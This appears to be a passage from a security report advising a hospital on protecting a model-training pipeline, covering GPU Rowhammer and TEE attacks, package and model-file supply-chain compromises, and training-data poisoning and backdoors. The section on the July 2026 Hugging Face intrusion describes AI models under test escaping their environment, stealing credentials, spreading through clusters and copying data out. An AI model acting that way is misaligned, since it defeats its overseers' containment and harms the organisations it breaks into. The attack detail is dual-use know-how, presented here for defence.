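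GPUs make isolation harder because they can read and write the computer's main memory without going through the processor. An input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) is hardware that limits which parts of main memory each device can reach. If the provider assigns a whole GPU to the hospital's virtual machine, the IOMMU has to stop that GPU from reaching anyone else's memory. Some systems leave the IOMMU off by default, so the hospital can't assume it is on.

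### What one GPU job leaves for the next

When customers take turns on a GPU, one customer's data can stay in its memory after their turn ends. Fixed partitions separate customers better. Nvidia's version, Multi-Instance GPU, gives each customer separate memory channels, but it doesn't isolate them as fully as separate cards would. *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (Zhang, Allen and colleagues, 2023) shows that programs in different partitions can signal each other through a shared component that translates memory addresses. The method needs a cooperating program in each partition, so it is more useful for smuggling data out than for spying on another customer.

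*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, January 2024) showed that some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear their local memory, a small, fast store beside the processing units, between programs. An attacker who could run a program on the same GPU could read the data left there by the previous one. One AMD card leaked about 181 megabytes for each query to a language model with 7 billion weights, enough to reconstruct the answer accurately. The manufacturers released or planned updates to clear or protect the memory, though some older devices were still vulnerable at the time of publication. Nvidia's GPUs did not have this flaw.

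### Memory errors that an attacker can cause

Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. If a program accesses one row thousands of times in quick succession, charge can leak from the neighbouring rows and flip bits there. An attacker can use this effect, called Rowhammer, to change data they have no permission to write. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to produce it on a separate graphics card, the Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud providers also rent out.

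In the experiment, the attacker and the victim took turns on the card, and error correction was off. The researchers tested each of four memory banks for about 30 hours and found eight bits that they could flip. They then exploited the way a popular memory manager reuses freed space to place the weights of the victim's model on those bits.

The damage depends on which bit flips. A number in the common 16-bit floating-point format has one sign bit s, five exponent bits that form the number e, and ten fraction bits that form m. Its value is normally

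(−1)^s × 2^(e−15) × (1 + m/1024).

For a weight of 0.5, e is 14, or 01110 in binary, and m is 0. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, which is 30, so the weight becomes 2^15, or 32,768. The flip adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 65,536. Nearly all weights in a trained network lie between −1 and 1, where this bit is always 0. Flipping the lowest fraction bit of 0.5 instead would change it by less than 0.0005. Many training runs use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits, in which flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38.

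Lin and colleagues tried four of their bit flips on five image classifiers. Two hit the top exponent bit and sharply reduced the accuracy of all five models, with ResNet50's falling from 80.26% to as low as 0.02%. The other two hit fraction bits and made almost no difference. On average, eight attempts were enough to hit a damaging weight and cut a model's accuracy by more than 99%.

These were finished models answering queries. During training, a weight of 32,768 would probably make the loss jump, and the hospital could go back to an earlier checkpoint. A smaller change could persist unnoticed, or further training might correct it.

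#### Error correction and the 2026 attack

In July 2025, Nvidia advised switching on error-correcting code (ECC), as quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026). On these cards, ECC appears to store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. It can correct one flipped bit per block and detect two, but if three flip, it may change the data to a wrong value without reporting an error. In the 2025 tests, ECC stopped the attack and slowed machine learning programs by 3% to 10%.

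ECC does not stop the successor attack. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) concentrates memory accesses on the rows that cause bit flips. Earlier attacks made just as many accesses to decoy rows, to divert the memory's built-in protection. On four workstation GPUs with ECC off, the new method flipped between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte, compared with 16 in 2025. With so many flips, some fall in the same protected block. The paper reports 387 blocks with two flipped bits and two with three.

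With ECC on, the A6000 had an error it couldn't repair about once an hour, and each error stopped every program on the card until a reset. The attack also gained root access (full administrative control) to the host computer by corrupting the GPU's page tables, the records that determine which memory each program can reach. *GPUBreach* (2026) had already taken over a single-customer machine this way, but turning on ECC defeated it. The new attack took about four days to prepare and under two minutes to carry out.

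The A6000 is the only card on which Lin and colleagues showed root access with ECC enabled, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported it for all four cards. The researchers had rented the other three from a cloud provider that gave them no way to enable ECC, which is a good reason for the hospital to ask its own provider about the setting.

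Nvidia now recommends using ECC together with the IOMMU. According to OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among research institutions, Nvidia says a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the route to the host. The experiment supports only "substantially limit". The researchers found 27 errors they could use. With 26 of them, the GPU stopped the attacker's program within about 10 milliseconds, and the attack they demonstrated in that time worked only with the IOMMU off. ECC did not detect the remaining error, which let them take over the host even with the IOMMU on.

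Data-centre GPUs look safer, although nobody has shown that they are immune. The 2026 attack caused no bit flips on an A30, and the 2025 attack caused none on an A100. Both cards use high-bandwidth memory, stacked close to the processor, instead of the A6000's graphics memory. But the researchers say a different access pattern might work on these cards, and neither study reports tests on an H100, a newer data-centre card.

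There is no sign yet of criminals using these attacks. When Sims covered a related GPU attack in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, he noted no reports of Rowhammer outside laboratories. The Next Web expects the 2026 code to become public on 15 November, which will make the attack easier to repeat. A driver update can't fully fix the hardware, so for most owners the practical defence is to keep untrusted programs off the card.

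### How a trusted execution environment starts

All the boundaries so far leave the provider in control. An administrator who runs the hypervisor can normally read the memory of the virtual machines on it, and encrypting the stored notes doesn't protect them once the training job has decrypted them. A trusted execution environment is hardware that isolates a computation and its memory from the machine's owner as well as from other users. For training, it has to cover both the main processor and the GPU. On an Nvidia H100 with a recent AMD or Intel processor, a job starts roughly as follows.

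1. The processor creates a confidential virtual machine. It encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor can't read, and records a cryptographic fingerprint of the software that starts inside.
2. The GPU starts in its confidential mode, checks the signature on its own internal software, records a fingerprint of it, and blocks outside access to its protected memory.
3. The GPU driver inside the virtual machine agrees on secret session keys with the GPU, so the hypervisor can carry their traffic but can't read it.
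4. The hospital's verification service, which runs outside the provider's control, sends a fresh random number. The processor and the GPU each return an attestation, a signed report that contains the fingerprints and that number. The number prevents an attacker from reusing an old report.
5. The service checks that the signatures lead back to the chip makers, that nobody has revoked the certificates, and that the fingerprints match the software the hospital approved.
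6. If everything matches, the hospital's key service releases the key to the patient notes, encrypted so that only this virtual machine can open it.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the notes in its protected memory. It encrypts each batch again before sending it to the GPU, which decrypts it on arrival.

Attestation shows which software started, but not whether it is harmless. If the approved training script contains hidden hostile code, the hospital will still verify the script and give it the key.

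Confidential computing also helps against Rowhammer, because Nvidia's version assigns whole GPUs to one virtual machine. Lin and colleagues note that an attacker then has no memory next to the victim's data, but they did not test other forms of the attack in that setting.

### Why training costs more than answering queries

Encryption adds little overhead when a single GPU does most of the work internally. Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU*, measured a slowdown below 7% for most language model queries, and almost none for large models. Training on many GPUs is different because they have to combine their gradients at every step, which sends data outside the protected chips.

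The hospital's gradients take up 16 gigabytes, as much space as the weights. In ring all-reduce, a common way of combining gradients, each of 64 GPUs sends about 31.5 gigabytes per step. Each GPU would therefore encrypt and send about 98 terabytes over the 3,125 steps of one pass through the notes.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* that exchanging data among four GPUs in trusted execution environments (TEEs) made each training step take about eight times as long as normal on average, and 41.6 times as long in the worst case. Overheads measured on inference queries therefore can't be used to predict how much a training run will slow down.

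The hospital's figure could be much lower. Training a small set of added weights and leaving the original 8 billion unchanged would considerably reduce the amount of data exchanged. Nvidia also says that its newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt traffic between GPUs in hardware at close to full speed, but that is a manufacturer's claim and doesn't automatically cover the network between the hospital's eight machines. A trial of a few hundred steps with the protection on and off would show the actual figure and take an hour or two of GPU time.

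### The physical attacks of 2025

Three sets of results in late 2025 showed that an attacker with physical access to a machine can defeat trusted execution with a cheap interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its socket. In *Battering RAM*, De Meulemeester and colleagues used a roughly $50 interposer to redirect memory accesses on machines with DDR4, an older type of memory. *WireTap* recorded encrypted DDR4 traffic and recovered a secret key that Intel processors use for attestation.

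*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) extended the recording method to DDR5, the memory current servers use, with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack works because the processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. The researchers could work out a processor's signing key by looking for repeats in the encrypted text while it was signing. The attack succeeded against both Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines.

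An attacker with an attestation key can forge the report in step 4. The hospital's service would then approve a machine with no protection and send it the key to the notes. The researchers also used their forged reports to undermine Nvidia's GPU protection, which depends on a trustworthy virtual machine at the other end.

Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind are outside the scope of what their products protect against, and AMD said it planned no fix. Nvidia excludes physical attacks too. This is consistent with the companies' documentation, but many customers buy trusted execution because they don't want to trust the company that houses the machine. Trusted execution still helps against a provider's remote administrator or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor. The attacks require both physical access and control of the host's software, so a dishonest provider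 could carry them out but another customer couldn't.

### Choosing for the hospital

| Option | Cost | Attackers it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated machines | The price of whole machines, even when idle | Other customers on the same hardware | The provider's staff, and hostile code in the hospital's own job |
| Virtual machines with whole GPUs on shared hardware | Usually a small loss of speed | Other customers, unless they have a hypervisor flaw | Hypervisor flaws and the provider's staff |
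| Trusted execution | Possibly a large slowdown in multi-GPU training, plus work on attestation and keys | Remote administrators and a compromised hypervisor | Physical attacks, and hostile code in the approved job |

The hospital should rent dedicated machines. It needs all eight GPUs in each of the eight machines, so sharing would save little, and having no other tenants removes the easiest route for most of the attacks described here. It should still run its training containers inside virtual machines, because a malicious container image could otherwise take over a host. The sensible hardware is data-centre GPUs with ECC on and the IOMMU enforced.

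The provider's own staff can still read the notes during training. The hospital can reduce that risk by removing names and other identifiers before the export and by requiring the provider to log administrative access. If the trial run shows a tolerable slowdown, the hospital should also add trusted execution. If the law or the hospital's ethics board requires that the provider never be able to read the notes, the hospital should train on machines in a building it controls, because the 2025 attacks rule out relying on trusted execution alone.

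An auditor should ask the provider for written confirmation that no other customer uses the machines during the run, and that staff clear the disks and GPU memory afterwards. On each machine, the auditor can check that the Container Toolkit is version 1.17.8 or later and that ECC and the IOMMU are active. The hospital should also set alerts for memory errors and unexpected GPU resets, although Lin and colleagues warn that the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand. If the hospital uses trusted execution, the most informative test is to change one harmless file in the approved software, start a job, and check that the key service does not release the key.

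## Keeping hostile code out: packages, model files and dataset loaders

Neither dedicated machines nor trusted execution protects the hospital from hostile code that its own training job starts. The job installs packages written by strangers, opens a model file from a public hub, and passes data through a loader, the code that turns stored files into training examples. Any of these steps can run an attacker's instructions with all the job's permissions, including access to patient notes.

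### Packages

A package is a bundle of reusable code. Python programmers get most of theirs from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public repository, through an installer called pip. Packages depend on other packages, which pip fetches automatically. A script that names a dozen may therefore install more than a hundred, and an attacker needs to get hostile code into only one of them.

#### Dependency confusion: PyTorch in December 2022

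Dependency confusion exploits an installer that looks for the same package name in more than one place. PyTorch, an open-source library for training models, offered its nightly builds (daily test versions) from its own index, along with a package they needed called torchtriton. Someone uploaded a different package to PyPI under that name. PyTorch reported on 31 December 2022 that pip gave the PyPI version precedence, so people who used pip to install a nightly build on Linux between 25 and 30 December received the uploaded package instead of PyTorch's own.

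The package contained a program that ran when other code loaded the package, which PyTorch did not do by default. The program collected environment variables, the SSH keys used to log in to other machines, and up to 1,000 files smaller than about 100 kilobytes from the user's home folder. It sent the data out inside encrypted DNS queries, the lookups that turn a name into a network address. A firewall that blocked web traffic but allowed lookups to any server would have let the data through.

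Wiz (2022) reported the creator's statement that they had meant no harm and had deleted the data. Victims could not verify this, so they still had to replace their keys. PyTorch renamed the dependency and registered a placeholder package on PyPI. Any organisation with private packages can have the same problem, including the hospital if its data team writes a package for cleaning notes and nobody reserves the name.

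#### A hijacked release: LiteLLM in March 2026

In a hijacked release, an attacker publishes a hostile version of a genuine package under its real name. This happened on 24 March 2026 to LiteLLM, a package that gives programs a single way to call many companies' language models. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the first of two hostile versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, appeared on PyPI at 10:39 UTC. PyPI blocked them after about 40 minutes. Dholakia and Jaff add in *Security Townhall Updates* that the project had worked with PyPI to delete both by 16:00. The project asks anyone who installed LiteLLM between 10:39 and 16:00 to check their version, and an auditor should search that whole period.

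LiteLLM's maintainers believe the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that ran in their automated build process. *MAL-2026-2144*, an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, states this origin as fact. Attackers had compromised Trivy, apparently used it to steal publishing credentials, and uploaded the packages directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's public source code remained clean, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack.

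The hostile code searched the machine for SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords, then encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled the project's own. Version 1.82.8 also added a type of file that Python processes each time it starts, so the code could run in programs that never used LiteLLM.

Some victims had LiteLLM only because another package depended on it. People who ran the project's official container image were safe because the image fixed the version of each package. The maintainers paused releases, replaced their credentials and compared earlier releases with the source code. They published a clean version through a rebuilt release process on 30 March. They told anyone who had run a hostile version to treat every credential on that machine as stolen.

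#### Extensions that tamper with the training run

Training also depends on a runtime, the software that carries out a model's arithmetic on a particular kind of chip. Runtimes accept third-party extensions because no developer can support every chip. An extension usually works directly on the numbers in memory, since copying them would slow the run. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a hostile extension for the widely used ONNX Runtime to find out what an attacker could do with this access.

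The extension could read and change gradients after the run computed them and before they updated the weights. Rahaman and colleagues estimate that a conventional backdoor attack must poison 5% to 10% of the training data, which for the hospital would be 10,000 to 20,000 notes. In one experiment with the extension installed, a single poisoned image was enough. The attacker hid a faint signal in the image, and the extension detected it, enlarged that image's gradient and replayed the gradient in later batches. The finished models responded to the trigger more than 97% of the time on three standard image datasets.

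In another experiment, the extension recorded the run's settings, such as the learning rate, and hid them in the finished weights or in the model's answers to particular questions. An outside accomplice recovered the settings without error in 19 combinations of model and dataset. Blocking the training machines' network connections would not have prevented this, because the settings left as part of the model.

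None of the five malware scanners flagged the extension. A digital signature would not have helped either, since it identifies the publisher but doesn't show how the code treats gradients. But these are laboratory results, and both attacks require an accomplice who shares a secret with the extension. Other runtimes also expose less than ONNX Runtime does. The LiteLLM attack, which the paper misdates to 2024, is a precedent for how such an extension might reach a victim, but it did not involve tampering with gradients.

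### Model files

Loading a pickle file can run hostile code because the format stores an object, such as a model, as instructions for rebuilding it. Some of these instructions make Python look up a function by name and call it. A legitimate model file uses them to recreate the arrays of weights, but a malicious file can name almost any function that Python can import, including one that starts another program.

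The safetensors format leaves out these instructions. The file begins with an index that lists the name, number type, shape and position of each array, and the rest is the numbers themselves, so a program reading it has nothing to execute. But the file doesn't describe how the arrays fit together, so the hospital needs code for the model's architecture from somewhere else, usually a library it already has. Some models on public hubs come with their own Python file for this purpose, and the hospital is running a stranger's code again if its software runs that file.

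Safetensors also does nothing about a backdoor in the weights, because the weights of a backdoored model are ordinary numbers.

#### Formats that claim to be safe

Users often want to restore a whole model from one file with one command. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined how five popular frameworks and five model-sharing hubs handle such files. They concentrated on tools that claimed to be secure while still restoring complete models, and found six previously unknown flaws that each let an attacker run code.

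Some of the flaws were in Keras, a framework whose recommended format describes a model in JSON, a plain-text data format. Keras's "safe mode" is on by default and blocks Python functions embedded in the file. JSON can't run code by itself, but the loader creates the Python objects it specifies, and an error in that step can let an attacker's file run code. Digregorio and colleagues conclude that no file format can guarantee safe loading. Their survey of practitioners also found that labels such as "safe mode" led people to trust these settings more than the evidence justified.

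| Format and setting | What the file contains | Risk of running code on loading or use |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, full loading | Pickle instructions for the whole model | Can run any code by design |
| PyTorch, weights only | Pickle instructions, read by a restricted loader | Low unless the restricted loader has a flaw |
| Keras, safe mode on | A JSON description and the weights | Researchers found ways to run code |
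| TensorFlow SavedModel | A graph of computations and the weights | Can run code by design |
| ONNX | A graph built from a fixed set of operations | Lower, because the format limits the operations |
| Safetensors | Named arrays of numbers | None from the file itself, barring a flaw in the reader |

#### What scanners miss

The Hugging Face hub held more than 2.1 million models when Digregorio and colleagues studied it. It checks each upload for known malware, lists suspicious components in pickle files, and uses two outside scanning services. Kaggle, another popular hub, does not publicly document any scanning. PyTorch Hub stores no models itself, and loading a model through it runs a script from the publisher's code repository.

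Scanners are good at catching careless attackers and those who reuse known code. They are much weaker against new methods, because a scanner must cover everything a loading program might do with a file. Rahaman and colleagues cite earlier work in which hostile model files got past scanners, and Digregorio and colleagues judge that most hubs and frameworks deal with the risk "partially at best". The hospital should reject any file that a scanner flags, but a clean result does not justify loading a pickle file on a machine with access to the notes.

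### Dataset loaders: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

When someone uploads a dataset to Hugging Face, the company's servers open and process it so that visitors can view and search it. In July 2026 an intruder used this service to break into the company's internal systems. The intruder was a set of OpenAI models under test (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July.

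#### Entry through dataset processing

A dataset on the hub can include settings that tell the loader where to find the dataset's files. The intruder uploaded a dataset whose settings pointed to files on the server's disk. Hugging Face restricted the web addresses from which the loader could fetch data, but the restriction did not cover local files, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze. The loader returned the contents of those files as if they were part of the dataset. This gave the intruder the loader's source code and the server's environment variables, which contained passwords and tokens.

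The intruder later found a setting that should have held a number but that the loader processed as a template (text with placeholders for a program to fill in). The template language could call Python's own functions, so the intruder used a crafted entry to run code on the server.

Hugging Face's first disclosure reported that both routes ran code. The summary of the later timeline, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), corrects this account. Only the template ran code, while the other route read files. A ban on running code from datasets would therefore have left the server's passwords exposed.

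#### Credential theft and spread

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the intruder's actions, the first at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 UTC on 13 July. Noze gives the daily totals.

| Date | Actions recovered | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Escape from the test environment and set-up of a control channel |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Takeover of cluster machines and entry to the internal network |
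| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Use of stolen credentials and access to source code |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, attempts to keep access, and clean-up |

The hijacked server was part of a Kubernetes cluster. From there the intruder reached the cloud provider's metadata service, which supplies each machine's credentials, and used those credentials to obtain more for the cluster. It also found the key the company used to sign identity tokens, so it could issue valid tokens of its own. On Saturday evening it took full control of one machine and spread to eleven.

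Later that evening, the intruder used a stolen credential for a shared account that had administrator rights over several clusters by mistake. With another stolen key, it joined the company's private network and could reach 181 devices. It also gained permission to change source code, and opened a pull request (a proposed change) to see how the automated build process would respond.

The attack relied on ordinary public services, as ShadowRay 2.0 did. The intruder sent instructions and stolen data through them, including through datasets on Hugging Face's own hub.

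Most of the 17,600 actions failed. In a passage quoted on the forum Hacker News, the company wrote that a capable human could have exploited the same weaknesses: unsafe dataset processing, exposed cloud metadata, overly broad access and long-lived credentials. The intruder differed from a human in how many routes it could try in a few days.

#### Detection and repair

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said that a system that sorts security alerts with a language model recognised the intrusion by connecting several of them. According to noze, the later timeline acknowledges that several tools raised alerts during the attack, but that their priority stayed too low and they were not connected in time. Both accounts can be true if the system connected the alerts late. The intruder did most of its work over a weekend, and one of the company's fixes was to ensure that a serious alert reaches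 a person within minutes on any day of the week.

The security team cut off the intruder's network access on Monday. It then closed the flaws in dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also tightened the rules on what could run in its clusters. According to noze, it blocked the dataset servers and similar workloads from reaching the metadata service. Commercial AI models refused to do much of the log analysis, so the team ran an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the logs inside the company.

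The confirmed losses were small compared with the access the intruder had gained. Hugging Face says the only customer content the intruder read was five datasets that appear to relate to security tests, along with some records of search queries. The company found no unauthorised changes to its source code, and its published packages and container images matched their expected fingerprints. Hugging Face reported these findings itself, though it also brought in outside forensic specialists.

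### Five defences and what they would have stopped

#### Pinned and signed dependencies

A pinned dependency list fixes the exact version of every package, including those that other packages bring in. It should also record a hash of each file, a fingerprint computed from its contents, so that the installer rejects any file that doesn't match. The LiteLLM attack is good evidence for pinning, because the project's pinned container image was unaffected while people who let pip choose the newest version were exposed. With recorded hashes, the installer would also have rejected the fake torchtriton package, but people who install nightly builds usually want files too new to have a recorded hash.

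The hospital still has to update its pins, because old versions accumulate known flaws. It could wait a week before adopting a new release. PyPI blocked the hostile LiteLLM versions in 40 minutes, and PyTorch learned of the false package within five days, so a week's delay would have avoided both attacks. The delay only works if someone else installs the release first and notices the problem. A named person should approve exceptions for urgent security fixes.

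A signature might not have stopped the LiteLLM attack, because the attackers could have stolen the signing key with the other credentials if it had been in the compromised build process. A signed provenance record, which links a package to the source code and build process that produced it, would have been more useful, because the attackers appear to have bypassed the official build. Neither measure helps against a runtime extension that was hostile from its first release.

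The hospital should pin its build tools too. It should also run its security scanners under an identity that can't publish packages or read patient notes, because attackers are suspected of having got into LiteLLM through a scanner.

An auditor can test the list by changing one character of a recorded hash and checking that the environment then fails to install on a clean machine.

#### An internal mirror

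An internal mirror is a server that holds the hospital's approved packages and model files. If training machines can install only from the mirror, a stranger's package on PyPI can't take the place of an internal one, and the torchtriton attack fails. But many mirrors go to PyPI for any package they don't hold. The hospital should turn this off, or at least reserve its internal names, because otherwise the mirror itself could fetch a stranger's package in place of an internal one.

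A mirror would have stopped the LiteLLM attack only if nobody had copied the new versions to it that morning. It would not have protected Hugging Face's dataset servers, whose purpose was to process files from strangers.

The mirror can itself become a way out of the network. OpenAI's models first reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in JFrog's package cache, Artifactory, which was one of the few outside connections their test environment allowed. JFrog has since fixed the flaw. The release notes for Artifactory 7.161.15 list eight flaws that OpenAI staff are credited with finding (Willison, 2026, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*), so an auditor who finds an older version should ask for an upgrade. It is safer still to have a separate machine download approved packages and transfer them to a mirror with no internet connection.

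To test the mirror, the auditor can try to install a harmless, unapproved PyPI package on a training machine. The installation should fail.

#### Non-executable formats

The hospital should accept model weights only as safetensors files and take the architecture code from its installed library. This stops an attacker from hiding code in a replacement model file, as Hawkins's team could with pickle. The training program should also refuse to load pickle files, since a written policy won't prevent a hurried data scientist from opening one.

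A plain table of text and urgency levels is enough for the notes. The format alone would not have protected Hugging Face, because the harm came from settings that its loader interpreted too freely. The hospital can avoid this by writing a small loader that reads fixed columns from a fixed folder and rejects any dataset that includes its own file paths, web addresses or templates. This would have blocked both routes into Hugging Face, but a public hub can't be as strict because it has to accept many kinds of dataset.

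#### Conversion in a disposable sandbox

When the hospital needs a model or dataset that exists only in a risky format, it can convert the file in a sandbox, an isolated environment that it deletes after one use.

1. A separate machine downloads the file, records its hash and copies it to the sandbox.
2. The sandbox starts from a clean image, as a virtual machine if possible. It can read that one file and write to one empty folder, and it has no credentials, no access to the metadata service, and no outbound network connection, including for DNS lookups.
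3. A program inside the sandbox loads the file and writes its contents in a plain format.
4. Another machine checks the result, without running anything in it, against the expected names, shapes and sizes.
5. The hospital deletes the sandbox and admits only the converted file to the training environment.

ryanvale (2026), in *下載 dataset 的那一刻，你其實已經在執行第三方程式*, a practitioner's commentary on the Hugging Face incident, gives similar advice. The author adds that a team should be able to state exactly what its sandbox isolates, since the word on a diagram proves nothing.

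In the Hugging Face case, keeping credentials out of the sandbox would have helped most. Blocking the network would not have stopped the file-reading attack, because the stolen text came back through the normal output of dataset processing. Without secrets in the sandbox, that output would have contained nothing useful. The template attack would still have run code, but on a machine with no passwords and no access to the rest of the cluster.

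A sandbox gives less protection against hostile packages, because training machines have to run packages outside it. A trial installation in the sandbox might have revealed LiteLLM's attempt to send data out, but it would miss code that stays inactive until real training starts. The hospital also can't rely on converting a model file to remove a backdoor, because conversion preserves the weights.

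The auditor can place a dummy password in an ordinary folder on the host machine and then, inside the sandbox, run a test file that tries to read the password, look up an outside address and contact the metadata service. All three attempts should fail.

#### Review of pipeline changes

The rule that a second person approves training code should also cover the dependency list, the loaders and the build process. This review is the best opportunity to stop a hostile runtime extension, because someone has to add the extension to the list. The reviewer should ask who maintains it and whether the run needs it, since saving the hospital an hour of computing doesn't justify giving a stranger access to its gradients.

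Mandatory approval could have kept the Hugging Face intruder from adding code to the main version with one stolen credential, provided that credential could not also approve the change. Review would not have protected LiteLLM's users, because the attackers never altered the source code. It would not have stopped the torchtriton attack either, because the name on the dependency list never changed.

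Approval can also come too late, because many build systems test a proposed change automatically before anyone has read it. An intruder may therefore be able to run code just by proposing a change. The hospital should run these tests without credentials and away from the notes. To check for credentials, the auditor can submit a harmless change that prints the names, but not the values, of the environment variables available to the test. If the list includes a cloud key or a publishing token, anyone who can propose a change can probably steal it.

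## Keeping hostile data out: poisoned training examples

A loader that accepts only text and urgency levels stops a dataset from running code, but it still passes every note to the model. So anyone who can add or edit notes can change what the model learns without modifying a script or package.

### How a poisoned note changes the weights

Each training step uses the average gradient of the 64 notes in a batch, so a poisoned note accounts for one sixty-fourth of one step, and later batches may undo its effect. To make a lasting change, an attacker needs enough poisoned notes that move the weights in the same direction, and few clean notes that move them the other way.

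If the attacker only wants to degrade the model, the honest notes push back hard. Suppose the attacker changes some letters about chest pain from "urgent" to "routine", so that a fraction q of all such letters has the wrong level. If the model gives the wrong level a probability p, its average loss on these letters is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p = q. With 5% of the letters changed, a well-trained model gives "routine" a probability of about 5% and still answers "urgent". The attacker would have to change more than half of them to reverse the answer. Rare conditions are much easier to attack, because if only 40 notes mention a disease, 41 false ones outnumber them.

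A backdoor avoids this contest by using a trigger phrase that no honest note contains. The attacker labels every note containing the phrase as "urgent", and among those notes q is 1, even if they make up only a thousandth of the dataset. The model's accuracy on ordinary letters stays the same. The attacker needs only enough notes for training to pick out the phrase as their common feature.

### Web data that changes after indexing or before a snapshot

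The hospital downloaded a base model already trained on web text, so it inherits any poison in that text. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed two ways an outsider with little money could poison such text.

The first, split-view poisoning, works on datasets that are lists of web addresses. Publishers of large image collections often distribute only the addresses and captions, because storing the images is expensive and raises copyright problems. Each user downloads the images, perhaps years later. By then some of the domains have expired, and anyone who buys them can serve different images from the same addresses. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

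The researchers bought some of these domains and returned error messages instead of images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To measure the effect, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the set, and trained a model on it. The model then misclassified the targeted image as they intended in 60% of cases. They also checked two of the datasets for signs that anyone had already used the attack and found none.

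The other method, frontrunning, exploits snapshots of pages that anyone can edit. Wikipedia copied its English articles twice a month in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it would copy a given article. An attacker can make a false edit just before then, and the snapshot will keep the edit even if moderators soon remove it from the live page. The researchers estimated that this would work for 6.5% of English articles, and for a median of 8.2% in the other languages they studied. Editing limits and account blocks would reduce these figures in practice.

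Some publishers have since responded by adding cryptographic hashes of the images to six datasets, and the most popular download tool can check them. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. Checking also discards a lot of harmless data, since websites often resize or recompress their images. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals.

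The researchers proposed delaying each Wikipedia snapshot and applying moderators' corrections before release. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. An attacker who knows about the delay can choose articles or languages with few moderators.

### Comments on other people's websites

An attacker can poison training data without owning a web page or editing an encyclopedia. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied public comment sections as another route. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted text into stored copies of web pages and followed it through the tools that prepare training data.

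About 3.4% of the 181,857 pages in the sample had comments. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of the pages that still contained them passed the filters. Multiplying the three gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Most of those pages don't accept comments, so the attacker would post only about 6,300, which an automated program could easily do. The 0.13% estimate comes from one public data pipeline, and it may be too high because some websites block automated comments in ways that can't be seen in a stored page.

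### Contractors and user feedback

The hospital's own notes are a more direct target than the web. Staff write them, doctors outside the group send the letters, and the hospital might pay contractors to label or clean them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that an attacker could infiltrate a contractor, but that researchers have studied this route much less than the web.

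Attackers can also poison training data through user feedback. The nurses confirm or change each urgency level, and if the hospital later trains on their corrections, every nurse account can add training examples. Chatbot developers commonly ask people which of two answers is better, then use the choices to train a reward model, which scores answers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme on backdoors, describes how false choices can turn a secret phrase into a command that unlocks harmful answers.

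### A participant who sends crafted updates

With federated learning, several hospital groups could train a model together without sharing notes. Each would compute an update to the weights from its own notes and send only the update to a central server. The server can't see the notes, so a dishonest participant can send any update it chooses without creating poisoned examples.

Robust aggregation combines participants' updates by a rule, such as the median, that a few extreme values can't control. Suppose five participants propose changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 50 to one weight. The mean is 10.8 because of a single participant's value, but the median is 1.0. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, gives 1.03. Another rule, Krum, selects an update that lies close to many of the others.

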